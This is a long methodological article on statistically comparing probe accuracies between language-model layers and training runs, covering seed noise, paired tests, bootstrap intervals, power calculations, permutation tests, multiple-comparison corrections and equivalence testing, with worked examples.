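Seed noise may also be smaller at early layers, in which case a small gap there could be real. One reason is that, by Jordan's calibration formula, the variance between equally good runs is proportional to the error rate, so scores near the ceiling should vary less. With 10,000 test examples, lowering the error rate from 20 to 3 percent cuts the standard deviation of the gap between two runs from 0.45 points to 0.17. A half-point gap is then 2.9 standard deviations instead of 1.1. The formula may not fit probes exactly, but noise measured at a layer where probes make many errors could greatly overstate the noise at a layer where they make few.

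There is also evidence that early layers themselves are more alike across runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models of 26 designs. They trained each design with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each of two 12-layer designs five times. They compared the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

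For each head in one run, they recorded its attention pattern on 100 prompts and looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. The stability of head i is

Sᵢ = average over the other runs of [maxⱼ (average similarity between heads i and j over the prompts)]

where j runs over the heads in that layer, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average stability was 1.0 at layer 1 and about 0.70 at layer 5. Across the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately, made the heads in these deeper models more stable without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text.

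If probe scores followed the same pattern, a half-point gap would be more convincing at layer 1 than at layer 5. But Bali and colleagues trained no probes, so their results are only indirect evidence about probe scores. A probe usually reads the residual stream, the running total of the outputs from all heads and other components. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, so middle layers may be less noisy for a probe than the results for heads suggest.

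Early heads are also highly stable for a partly mechanical reason. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early layer tend to resemble each other, while those in middle layers are more distinct. When all the heads in a layer are similar, each will have a close match in another run.

They measured the residual stream with CKA, which has a different weakness. Ding and colleagues found that it can miss a change that lowers a probe's score by 17 points. The two teams used different versions of CKA, so that figure may not apply exactly, but a high CKA score can't rule out differences of half a point. Conversely, activations can differ without affecting a probe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that runs of BERT encoded properties in almost entirely different directions and still got similar scores.

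None of this reliably shows how the noise in probe scores changes with depth. A researcher who uses the noise at layer 8 to judge a gap at layer 3 could therefore dismiss a real gap if layer 3 is less noisy, or accept a false one if it is noisier.

### Why six layers are not six confirmations

Suppose one model scores about half a point higher than another at every layer from 1 to 6. The six gaps aren't independent, so their matching signs are weaker evidence of a difference between the recipes than six independent gaps would be. If the gaps were independent and the recipes equally good, all six would have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3 percent.

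All six come from the same two training runs. In a simple transformer, the activations at layer l + 1 are

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + update(hₗ)

so everything present at layer 1 is still part of the sum at layer 6. (BERT also rescales the sum at each layer.) If one run happened to end up with slightly better embeddings, its probes could score higher at all six layers. The probes also share their test examples, so the same borderline sentences can favour the same model each time.

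How much this matters depends on how strongly the gaps at different layers correlate when both recipes are retrained with new seeds. The values in the table hold if the gaps are normally distributed, the recipes are equally good, and the correlation is the same for every pair of layers. If that correlation is ρ, averaging six gaps reduces the variance only as much as averaging 6/(1 + 5ρ) independent gaps would.

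| Correlation between layers | Chance that all six gaps have the same sign | Equivalent number of independent gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the gaps at all six layers will usually have the same sign even when the two recipes are equally good. Averaging over the layers reduces the standard deviation by only about 4 percent.

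Ding and colleagues provide some evidence on how closely the layers of one run are related. By PWCCA, layer 7 of a BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model trained with another seed. CKA and Procrustes gave weaker results. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of another run from layers 4 and 10 of the same run, and Procrustes could distinguish it from layers of the same run that were at least four or five layers away, but adjacent layers of one run remained close by both measures. Ding and colleagues did not calculate significance for the differences between measures on their 120 sets of activations, because sets that share a seed are not independent.

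If the researcher fits each layer's probe with its own seed, six gaps with the same sign are unlikely to result from unlucky probe fits. This agreement between layers helps support a claim about the two checkpoints, but does little to support one about the recipes, for which she needs new runs. Six new pairs of runs would be independent, so if the recipes did not differ, the probability that all six pairs favoured the same one at layer 3 would be 1/32.

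The experimenter should also probe layer 0. If the gap is already there, the later layers may only be passing it on, and a gap at layer 3 is little evidence of what the first three layers do. If she tests several layers and picks the one with the most impressive gap, she also needs to correct for multiple tests.

### Whether a real gap matters

With enough runs and test examples, a researcher can distinguish even a tiny gap from noise, but the gap may not be important. Researchers often care about probe scores because they assume that a model that encodes a property more clearly will also use it better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for syntax in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

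They trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which others. To measure behaviour, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatically acceptable. A model gets a pair right if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 test sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line across the models,

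BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

and looked at whether the slope β₁ differed from zero. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains, after a correction that can make it negative.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

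None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. The 95 percent interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from its p-value, is about −0.04 to 0.30. Even at the upper end, a half-point gap in probe score would correspond to a difference of only 0.15 points on BLiMP.

Results on single phenomena added little evidence. Two of the three probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, which is whether words such as "himself" match the noun they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover information about word meaning that does not depend on context, and it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms even though it had nothing to do with syntax. They therefore warn against reading much into an isolated correlation.

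They also looked at individual sentences. For four difficult test sets, they identified the link between words that seemed most relevant to the right answer, such as the link between a subject and its verb. On three of the four, for most models, whether the probe found this link matched whether the model got the pair right in only 40 to 60 percent of cases. That is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated and each succeeded half the time.

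The study did not test early-layer gaps directly. It used each model's best layer and subtracted each word's layer-0 vector from the activations to reduce the influence of word meaning. It also compared very different models, whose other strengths and weaknesses could hide an effect of syntax. A gap between two versions of one recipe might track behaviour more closely. But a researcher would still have to measure behaviour before claiming that a gap at layer 3 affects it.

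A small gap can matter in itself if the probe is built for practical use, as with Kramár and colleagues' probes for detecting cyberattacks. Raising accuracy from 97 to 97.5 percent removes a sixth of the errors, which could matter a lot in a system that checks millions of requests. The same half point may be irrelevant to someone asking where in a network a property emerges. The smallest gap worth detecting depends on the purpose of the comparison, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the scores.

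## Testing a gap between two models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training recipe B makes a property easier to read at layer 3 than recipe A. She trains each recipe five times, probes all ten runs on the same test examples, and averages each run's scores over probe seeds. These are her scores in percent, which are invented.

| Row | Recipe A | Recipe B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
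| 1 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 81.3 | 81.8 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The average gap is half a point. Whether it stands out from the noise depends on how she trained the ten runs.

### Why ten scores give two answers

If the ten runs have no starting weights in common, the order of the rows is arbitrary and she can only compare the two averages. The scores have a variance of 0.20 for A and 0.15 for B, so the standard error of the gap is

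√(0.20/5 + 0.15/5) ≈ 0.26

The 95 percent interval extends 2.31 standard errors to either side of the gap. This multiple comes from the t distribution and is larger than the usual 1.96 because she estimated each variance from only five runs. The interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so the recipes could be equally good. The p-value is about 0.10.

Now suppose each B run started from the finished A checkpoint in the same row, for instance to train it further on new data. The last column then shows the effect of the extra training on each checkpoint. The five differences have a standard deviation of only 0.14, which gives a standard error of 0.14/√5 ≈ 0.063. With five differences, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the p-value is about 0.001.

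The second interval is narrower because checkpoints that scored well before the extra training also scored well after it. An unpaired comparison counts those differences between checkpoints as noise, while a paired comparison subtracts them. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general formula for n pairs:

Var(paired gap) = Var(unpaired gap) − (2/n) × Cov(A, B)

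Here the covariance between the two columns is 0.165, so pairing the runs reduces the variance of the estimated gap from 0.070 to 0.004. Five pairs estimate the gap as precisely as 88 unrelated runs of each recipe would.

### When pairing is legitimate

She has to pair the runs by how she trained them, and fix the pairs before she sees any scores, because sorting makes any two lists of scores look closely related. If she sorted ten unrelated runs from worst to best within each recipe and matched them in that order, she would get exactly the five differences in the table and the same narrow interval.

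A shared starting checkpoint is a sound basis for pairing. Runs can also be paired by seed number, but this may not help. It helped a great deal in Sharma's experiments, which simulated an economy of 100 households whose government learned its tax policy with or without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both versions. The measure of wealth inequality was 0.039 lower with the basic income. The interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

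In that simulator the seed also set the households' initial conditions and the random events they faced, so both versions simulated much the same history. Two neural networks trained from scratch with the same seed may have much less in common. Kwok and colleagues changed a single weight at the start of training and got a separate solution, so networks trained with two different recipes could end up about as far apart with the same seed as with different seeds. If the architectures differ, the same seed doesn't even produce the same initial weights.

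When the scores are uncorrelated, pairing removes no variance and makes the interval a fifth wider, because the multiple rises from 2.31 to 2.78. Sharma notes that a negative correlation would make the paired estimate itself more variable than the unpaired one. The researcher should therefore choose the analysis based on the design, rather than run both and report the narrower interval.

Pairing also narrows the conclusion a researcher can draw. If model B is model A with extra training on new data, the paired gap measures the combined effect of the new data and the extra steps. To isolate the effect of the data, the researcher would have to train each A checkpoint on the old data for the same number of extra steps and compare the two continuations.

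### MultiBERTs and the Multi-Bootstrap

Both intervals describe the recipes on one test set. To generalize to other inputs of the same kind, the analysis must also account for the choice of test examples. Sellam and colleagues developed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for this purpose alongside their 25 BERT runs. They trained each run for two million steps and released all 25 final checkpoints.

The method needs a table for each recipe, with a row for each test example and a column for each run. Each cell shows whether that run's probe got that example right.

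1. Draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Separately, draw as many test examples as there are, again with replacement. Use the same drawn examples for both recipes.
3. Compute each recipe's average score for the drawn runs on the drawn examples, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.
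5. Sort the resulting gaps. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval. The share of gaps with the wrong sign is the p-value for the claim that one recipe is better.

If a run has several probes, the method averages over them within each draw so that extra probe fits aren't counted as extra runs. How the method draws runs depends on which of three designs the study has.

| Design | Example | How to draw the runs |
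|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 25 new runs against one released checkpoint | Draw only the new runs, and see where the baseline's score falls in their interval |
| Paired | Each B run starts from an A checkpoint | Draw pairs, so that both recipes use the same rows |
| Unpaired | Separately trained runs | Draw the runs of each recipe independently |

Sellam and colleagues advise caution when the baseline is a single fixed checkpoint, because you can't estimate from one checkpoint how much results vary between training runs of the same recipe. For the unpaired design, they assume that the two recipes' errors are uncorrelated, which makes the interval too wide if the errors are positively correlated.

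They tried the method on gender bias, using what amounts to a probe. For each BERT run, they froze the weights and trained five small classifiers on the activations to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They then tested the classifiers on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly the classifier links each occupation to one gender and the occupation's actual gender proportions in the United States.

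The bias score varied from about 0.1 to 0.7 between BERT runs. Sellam and colleagues trained every run for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had swapped some gendered pronouns. Afterwards the scores ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, so the two ranges overlapped. But the score fell for most runs, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave an average drop of 0.162 with a p-value of 0.001.

They also trained 25 new runs on the altered text from the beginning. These averaged 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the runs trained on it only at the end. The comparison was unpaired because the new runs did not start from the old checkpoints. The p-value depended heavily on what the bootstrap resampled.

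| Drawn at random | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

Someone who resampled only the runs, not the occupations, would have reported a clear benefit from training on the altered text throughout. That benefit holds for these 60 occupations but might not appear with another 60.

Drawing only test examples creates the opposite problem. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language models that send each word to a few specialised subnetworks, used this method to compare two runs of one configuration. The loss differed by 0.013, with a 95 percent interval from 0.005 to 0.021. The interval excludes zero, so the two checkpoints differ by this test even though they were trained the same way.

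### The bootstrap with few runs

Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap gives correct intervals when the numbers of runs and examples are both large. They also use it with only five pairs of runs to compare BERT after one million and two million training steps. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7 to 84.4 percent, with a p-value below 0.001. The proof doesn't cover so few runs, and there are good reasons to expect the intervals to be too narrow.

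In the invented example, resampling only the runs gives an unpaired bootstrap interval from just above zero to about 0.95, while the t interval from the same ten scores included zero. The bootstrap treats each model's five scores as the whole population, which understates the variance by a fifth, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating that variance from so few runs.

In the paired version, all five differences are positive, so every redrawn set of pairs also has a positive average, and the p-value from redrawing pairs alone is zero. But if the extra training had no effect and each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have the same sign 1 time in 16.

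With three pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. This is because 1 in 27 redraws consists of the smallest difference picked three times, and the same holds for the largest, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval leaves out at each end. If the differences are symmetric around the true gap, the interval contains the true gap only 75 percent of the time. For scores that follow a bell curve, it does so roughly 85 percent of the time with five pairs and about 93 percent with 25.

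A researcher with five runs is therefore better off using the t interval to account for noise between runs. To extend her claim to new inputs, she can resample only the test examples, compute the variance of the resulting gaps and add it to the squared standard error. This counts the noise from each run's luck with particular examples twice, so the resulting interval tends to be too wide.

### How many runs to train

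Before training anything, she can estimate how many runs it would take to detect a gap that matters to her. The usual target is 80 percent *power*: if the gap is real, the test should find it four times out of five. For an unpaired test at the 5 percent level, the number of runs per recipe is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance between runs and δ is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. In the example, the two recipes' variances average 0.175.

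| Gap to detect | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 11 |
| 0.2 points | 69 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes a normal distribution, so it slightly underestimates that number when few runs are needed. For the half-point gap, a t-test needs 12 runs rather than 11. With five runs per recipe and no pairing, she would have had just under a 40 percent chance of detecting the gap if B really were half a point better.

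For a paired design, the factor is 7.85 and σ² is the variance of the differences, which is 0.02 here. For a gap of 0.2 points, the formula gives four pairs, or six or seven after correcting for the small sample. An unpaired design needs 69 runs of each recipe. If a study can start both versions from the same checkpoints, pairing saves far more compute than any change to the probe.

These numbers depend on the estimate of the variance, which is imprecise with only ten runs. The true variance could plausibly be from a bit under half to almost four times that estimate, so testing the half-point gap might take as few as 5 runs per recipe or as many as 40.

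The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter, not the observed gap. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that power calculated from the observed result adds no information beyond its p-value.

### The smallest p-value that a few runs allow

A *permutation test* doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. If the recipes don't differ, the labels A and B are arbitrary, so the researcher reassigns them in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 30 of them, the gap is half a point or more in either direction, so the p-value is 30/252, or 0.12, close to the 0.10 from the t-test.

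With three runs per recipe, a permutation test has only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two recipes' labels gives a gap of the same size, so at least two of the 20 assignments always match the observed gap. The two-sided p-value therefore can't go below 2/20 = 0.1, however large the gap is.

| Runs per recipe | Smallest p-value, unpaired | Smallest p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
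| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

In the paired test, she swaps the labels only within each pair, which leaves fewer possible arrangements. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.063, which the example already reaches, so the test can't be significant at the 5 percent level. The t-test gave 0.001 because it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which lets it use how tightly they cluster around 0.5. Five differences are far too few to check that assumption. With a sixth pair in the same direction, the permutation test would be significant at the 5 percent level without it.

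### Testing every layer

Comparing two models at several layers raises the chance of finding a false gap. If the recipes are equally good and the layers are independent, a researcher who tests 12 layers at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of finding at least one. Neighbouring layers of one run depend on each other, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

She can avoid the problem by naming one layer before looking at the scores. A test of layer 3 alone needs no correction if she chose that layer based on an earlier study, a theory or a separate set of runs.

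Otherwise she can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0042 for 12 layers. The paired t-test at layer 3 passes with a p-value of 0.001. The unpaired test fails, as it did without the correction. A permutation test with five unpaired runs per recipe could never pass, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.008. The correction is valid however the layers depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when they are closely related.

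Testing the whole curve at once makes use of that dependence.

1. At each layer, divide the gap by its standard error, and note the largest result in either direction.
2. Reassign the labels A and B among the runs, moving each run's entire curve together.
3. Recompute the largest result, and repeat this for every possible assignment of labels.
4. The p-value is the share of assignments whose largest result is at least as large as the real one.

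Because every curve stays intact, the shuffled data keep the dependence between layers. The models count as different at any layer where the real result exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled maxima. For a claim about the whole network, it is simpler to average each run's scores over all layers and test the averages once.

Researchers making dozens of comparisons often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported rather than the chance of reporting any. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, applied it to models that analyse recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They measured how much pretraining improved the final score for 30 combinations of model and dataset, pairing the results over five seeds. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in nine cases, and five of these remained significant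 after the correction.

### Choosing the layer on the test data

It is also a mistake to check the test scores at every layer and report only the most impressive result. Suppose the recipes are equally good and the gap at each of 12 layers has a standard error of 0.26, as in the unpaired example. If the layers were independent, the largest gap in favour of B would average 1.63 standard errors, or 0.43 points, which is nearly the half point she set out to test. Dependence between the layers lowers this average.

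Jeon and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a model's best layer, by its score on the test data and by its score on separate validation data. They probed every stage of five published EEG models and one of their own on three datasets, with both pretrained and random weights, and chose the best layer both ways for each of the 36 resulting curves. Choosing on the test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

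Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data also changed whether intermediate layers appeared better than the output layer. In 9 of the 36 curves, an intermediate layer chosen on test data appeared to beat the output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output layer. For the model LuMamba on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, an apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. An intermediate layer kept its advantage in 11 curves. In the largest of these cases, an untrained network produced the same peak, so the peak came from the architecture and not from what the model had learned.

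The 0.034 is partly an exaggeration, because the highest test score can't be lower than the test score of any other layer, so the difference is never negative. But it also includes cases where noisy validation data led to a layer that really was worse. The Alzheimer's dataset has only 157 validation examples and 159 test examples, and the test examples come from four people. Choosing a layer on validation data gives an unbiased test score for that layer, but doesn't guarantee that the layer is a good choice.

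Comparing two models at their own best test layers favours the one with more layers or a noisier curve, because it is more likely to get a lucky score. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, reduces this risk by choosing the layer in two stages. The first uses one probe seed to scan all the layers and pick a few candidates. The second uses seven other seeds to choose between the candidates and compute the reported score. A layer that became a candidate through one lucky probe fit will probably be rejected in the second stage. But all eight seeds probe the same checkpoint, so a layer that happened to turn out well in that training run keeps its advantage. To support a claim about training recipes, the researcher would have to choose the layer on some training runs and test the gap on others.

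### Overlapping intervals

Many papers plot two curves with error bars and conclude that the models don't differ wherever the bars overlap. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) make this an explicit rule in *Probing with Noise*. They retrain each probe 50 times, compute a 99 percent interval for the average score, and treat two averages as not significantly different if their intervals overlap.

Requiring that the two 95 percent intervals not overlap is too strict. If two independent averages have the same standard error, s, their intervals separate only when the averages are more than 2 × 1.96 × s = 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a direct test needs a gap of only 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s. When the gap is between 2.77s and 3.92s, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96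 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although a direct test gives a p-value of 0.03.

The rule is even stricter with 99 percent intervals. If the standard errors are equal, two intervals separate only when the p-value for the difference is below about 0.0003. Klubička and Kelleher can therefore trust the differences they find, at least as far as probe noise is concerned, but they may miss smaller ones.

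One of their results shows the size of the effect. They replaced the direction of each GloVe word vector with a random one, kept its length, and tested how well a probe could recognise verb tense from the result. The probe scored 0.5013 ± 0.0025, where 0.5 is chance, and random guesses scored 0.4981 ± 0.0022. The intervals overlap, but a direct test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The rule probably still led to the right conclusion here, because a second random baseline scored 0.4997 and a p-value of 0.01 is not remarkable among so many comparisons.

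Overlap between error bars is most misleading when the runs are paired. In the invented example, the 95 percent intervals are 80.7 to 81.9 for A and 81.3 to 82.3 for B. They overlap by more than half a point, and A's interval includes B's average. Yet if the runs are paired, the interval for the gap is 0.3 to 0.7, which excludes zero. Separate error bars don't show how the runs are paired, so a researcher with paired runs should plot the difference within each pair.

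The mistake also occurs outside machine learning. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists it among the common misreadings of confidence intervals in ecology and evolution. The remedy is always to calculate an interval for the difference.

### When a test finds no gap

The unpaired test of layer 3 found no significant gap, but its interval reached 1.1 points, so it did not show that the recipes are equally good. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, stress that such a result can mean either that there is no difference worth caring about or that there is one and the data are too few or too noisy to reveal it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that in model evaluation, too, a small enough test can't detect any difference.

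An *equivalence test* can show that a gap is smaller than some margin, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, at the smallest difference that would matter. For a margin of *m* points, the test has two parts.

1. Test whether the data rule out a gap of −*m* or lower.
2. Test whether the data rule out a gap of *m* or higher.

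If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, the recipes are equivalent to within *m* points. Checking that a 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely between −*m* and *m* gives the same result. The interval is 90 percent because each test allows a 5 percent error on one side.

In the unpaired example, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99. With a margin of half a point, the data show neither a difference at the usual significance level nor equivalence. With a margin of one point, the recipes just count as equivalent. In the paired example, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.63, so B is clearly better than A and also equivalent to it within one point. Tomek and colleagues consider this a useful result and not a contradiction, because the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

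The choice of margin can decide whether two models count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of routing designs. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, five pairs were equivalent; with 0.03, all ten were. If the margin isn't fixed beforehand, a researcher can choose the one that gives the answer she wants.

Showing equivalence takes about as many runs as showing a difference. If two recipes are exactly equal, an unpaired equivalence test needs roughly 17.1 × σ²/*m*² runs per recipe for 80 percent power, where *m* is the margin. With the variance from the example, that is 12 runs per recipe for a margin of half a point and 75 for a margin of 0.2. The test needs more runs if the true gap is nonzero but inside the margin.

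A probe that can't detect the property can also produce a narrow interval. Carmichael's probes predict where a language model makes errors that its own confidence doesn't reveal. On one small model, probes with too little training data gave almost the same low score with every seed, and the score rose to a good level only once there was enough data. Two models probed with too little data could therefore look equivalent because the probe fails on both. A sensible check is to include a model that should differ. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a different type of router as this check, and the test distinguished it from the others.

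### Small differences between pretraining objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, drew a conclusion that calls for an equivalence test. They pretrained BERT with five different objectives. In the standard one, the model predicts hidden words. In another, it predicts only the remainder when the sum of the numerical codes of a hidden word's letters is divided by five, a task with no obvious link to grammar or meaning. They probed every layer for nine properties of sentences and reported "strong evidence that there are only small differences" between objectives with and without such a link.

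Their paper gives the average and standard deviation over three runs for every layer, which is enough to calculate 90 percent intervals. The table compares the two objectives just described, each at its best layer. A positive gap means the letter-code model scored higher.

| Property | Hidden words | Letter codes | Gap | 90% interval | Gap at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | 96.0 | 92.9 | −3.1 | −4.7 to −1.5 | −2.9 |
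| Depth of its parse tree | 41.5 | 43.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 | −4.4 |
| Its main constituents | 76.9 | 81.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 to 5.1 | −4.8 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 86.5 | 82.7 | −3.8 | −4.3 to −3.3 | −6.6 |
| Tense of the main verb | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Subject singular or plural | 87.4 | 89.1 | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 | −3.6 |
| Object singular or plural | 83.8 | 84.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 | −0.8 |
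| One word replaced | 61.7 | 54.0 | −7.7 | −8.5 to −6.9 | −4.4 |
| Two clauses swapped | 65.5 | 68.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 | −4.6 |

With a margin of one point, the two models are equivalent on none of the nine properties. With a margin of two points, they are equivalent on verb tense and object number. On three other properties the whole interval lies beyond two points, and the remaining four are undecided. Papers in this field discuss gaps of half a point, so differences of four to eight points are hard to call small.

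Part of the original argument survives. At the best layers, the letter-code model is ahead on six of the nine properties, so the more natural objective has no general advantage there. One of the paper's examples is also stronger than its text suggests. The text reports that the hidden-word model scored 83.6 percent on the main constituents, but the paper's table lists that score under another objective. The table gives the hidden-word model 76.9 percent, well below the letter-code model.

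At layer 3, however, the hidden-word model leads on all nine properties, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. The letter-code model is still at chance on two of them, the swapped words and the replaced word. Comparing the models at their best layers hides this lead, because the letter-code model reaches its best scores between layers 8 and 12 for everything except sentence length. The training objective may considerably affect how early in the network these properties become readable.

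All of this evidence, including the nine gaps at layer 3, comes from a single pair of checkpoints. Alajrami and Aletras do not report repeating the pretraining, and the three runs behind each average appear to be three fits of the probe, so the intervals leave out training noise. The two models also differ in more than their objectives, because the hidden-word model was trained with steps twice as large. Establishing either "small differences" or "a large difference at layer 3" as an effect of the objectives would require pretraining each model several times with matched settings.

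## Working with one training run per model

Most people who compare two models have downloaded one checkpoint of each and can't train either again, so they can't measure the spread between runs. Developers often have only one run per model too. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of pretraining methods at its scale seldom include repeated runs, and cites two, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, with only one run per method. In its own experiments, one of the three runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter setting diverged. A team that had trained only that run would have drawn a very different conclusion about the setting.

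### Claiming less

The simplest option is to claim only that one checkpoint scores higher than the other, which takes no new training runs. That is enough for a company that wants to build a detector on one of the two. Even many runs might not show that better training data, for example, caused the gap, because models from different developers usually also differ in size, vocabulary and length of training.

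### Borrowing a noise scale

To say something about recipes, a researcher can take the noise scale from somebody else's repeated runs. If scores at a layer have a standard deviation of *s* across training seeds, the gap between two single runs is significant at the 5 percent level when it exceeds 2.77*s*. Since the borrowed *s* may be wrong for her models, it helps to calculate how wrong it would have to be:

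margin = gap/(2.77*s*)

If *s* is 0.05 points, a half-point gap has a margin of 3.6, so it would stay significant even if the models being compared were three times as noisy as the ones used to estimate *s*. If *s* is 0.15, the margin is only 1.2, and the gap would lose significance if the compared models were even modestly noisier.

Mismatches can be large. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model ten times on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, and scored each run at 21 points during training. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with sampling errors calculated from their published intervals.

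| Test | Questions | Standard deviation over seeds | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions), answering with a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, answering with the text of the option | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
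| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

For the same ten models, seed noise is ten times as large on COPA as on HellaSwag. The two MMLU rows use the same questions, but their noise differs by a factor of 2.6 because of the answer format. On 5 of Madaan and colleagues' 14 tests, the seed noise is larger than one standard error from sampling. They describe it as generally well below the 95 percent sampling interval, but that interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

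When the noise estimate comes from other models, the task has to match first, including its format and test examples. For a layer plot, the layer and the type of probe must match too. Model size and training data come next. In PolyPythias, only the largest models had runs that went wrong, so noise measured on small models may miss a kind of failure that occurs in larger ones. The stage of training may matter less, at least towards the end. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread of scores stayed roughly constant as the scores improved, and suggest that their figures may also hold for longer training.

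The researcher can get most of these matches by downloading a set of repeated runs and probing them with her own sentences, layer and probe settings. This takes no training beyond the probes. Besides their own 50 runs and the MultiBERTs, van der Wal and colleagues list ten runs of GPT-2 at 124 and 355 million parameters. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) added twenty runs at a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter checkpoints are not public, so for larger models she has to extrapolate, and a margin of 1.2 is then very weak evidence that a gap is real.

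### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so a researcher may be able to do several runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two training objectives by fine-tuning the same half-billion-parameter base checkpoint three times with each. On a test of repairing corrupted code, the worst run with the new objective had a first-attempt success rate 4.4 percentage points higher than the best run with the old one.

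Three runs of each method are too few for a permutation test to reach significance. The evidence is still strong, because the two methods' averages differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points, while each method's original run was within 0.15 points of the average of its two repeats.

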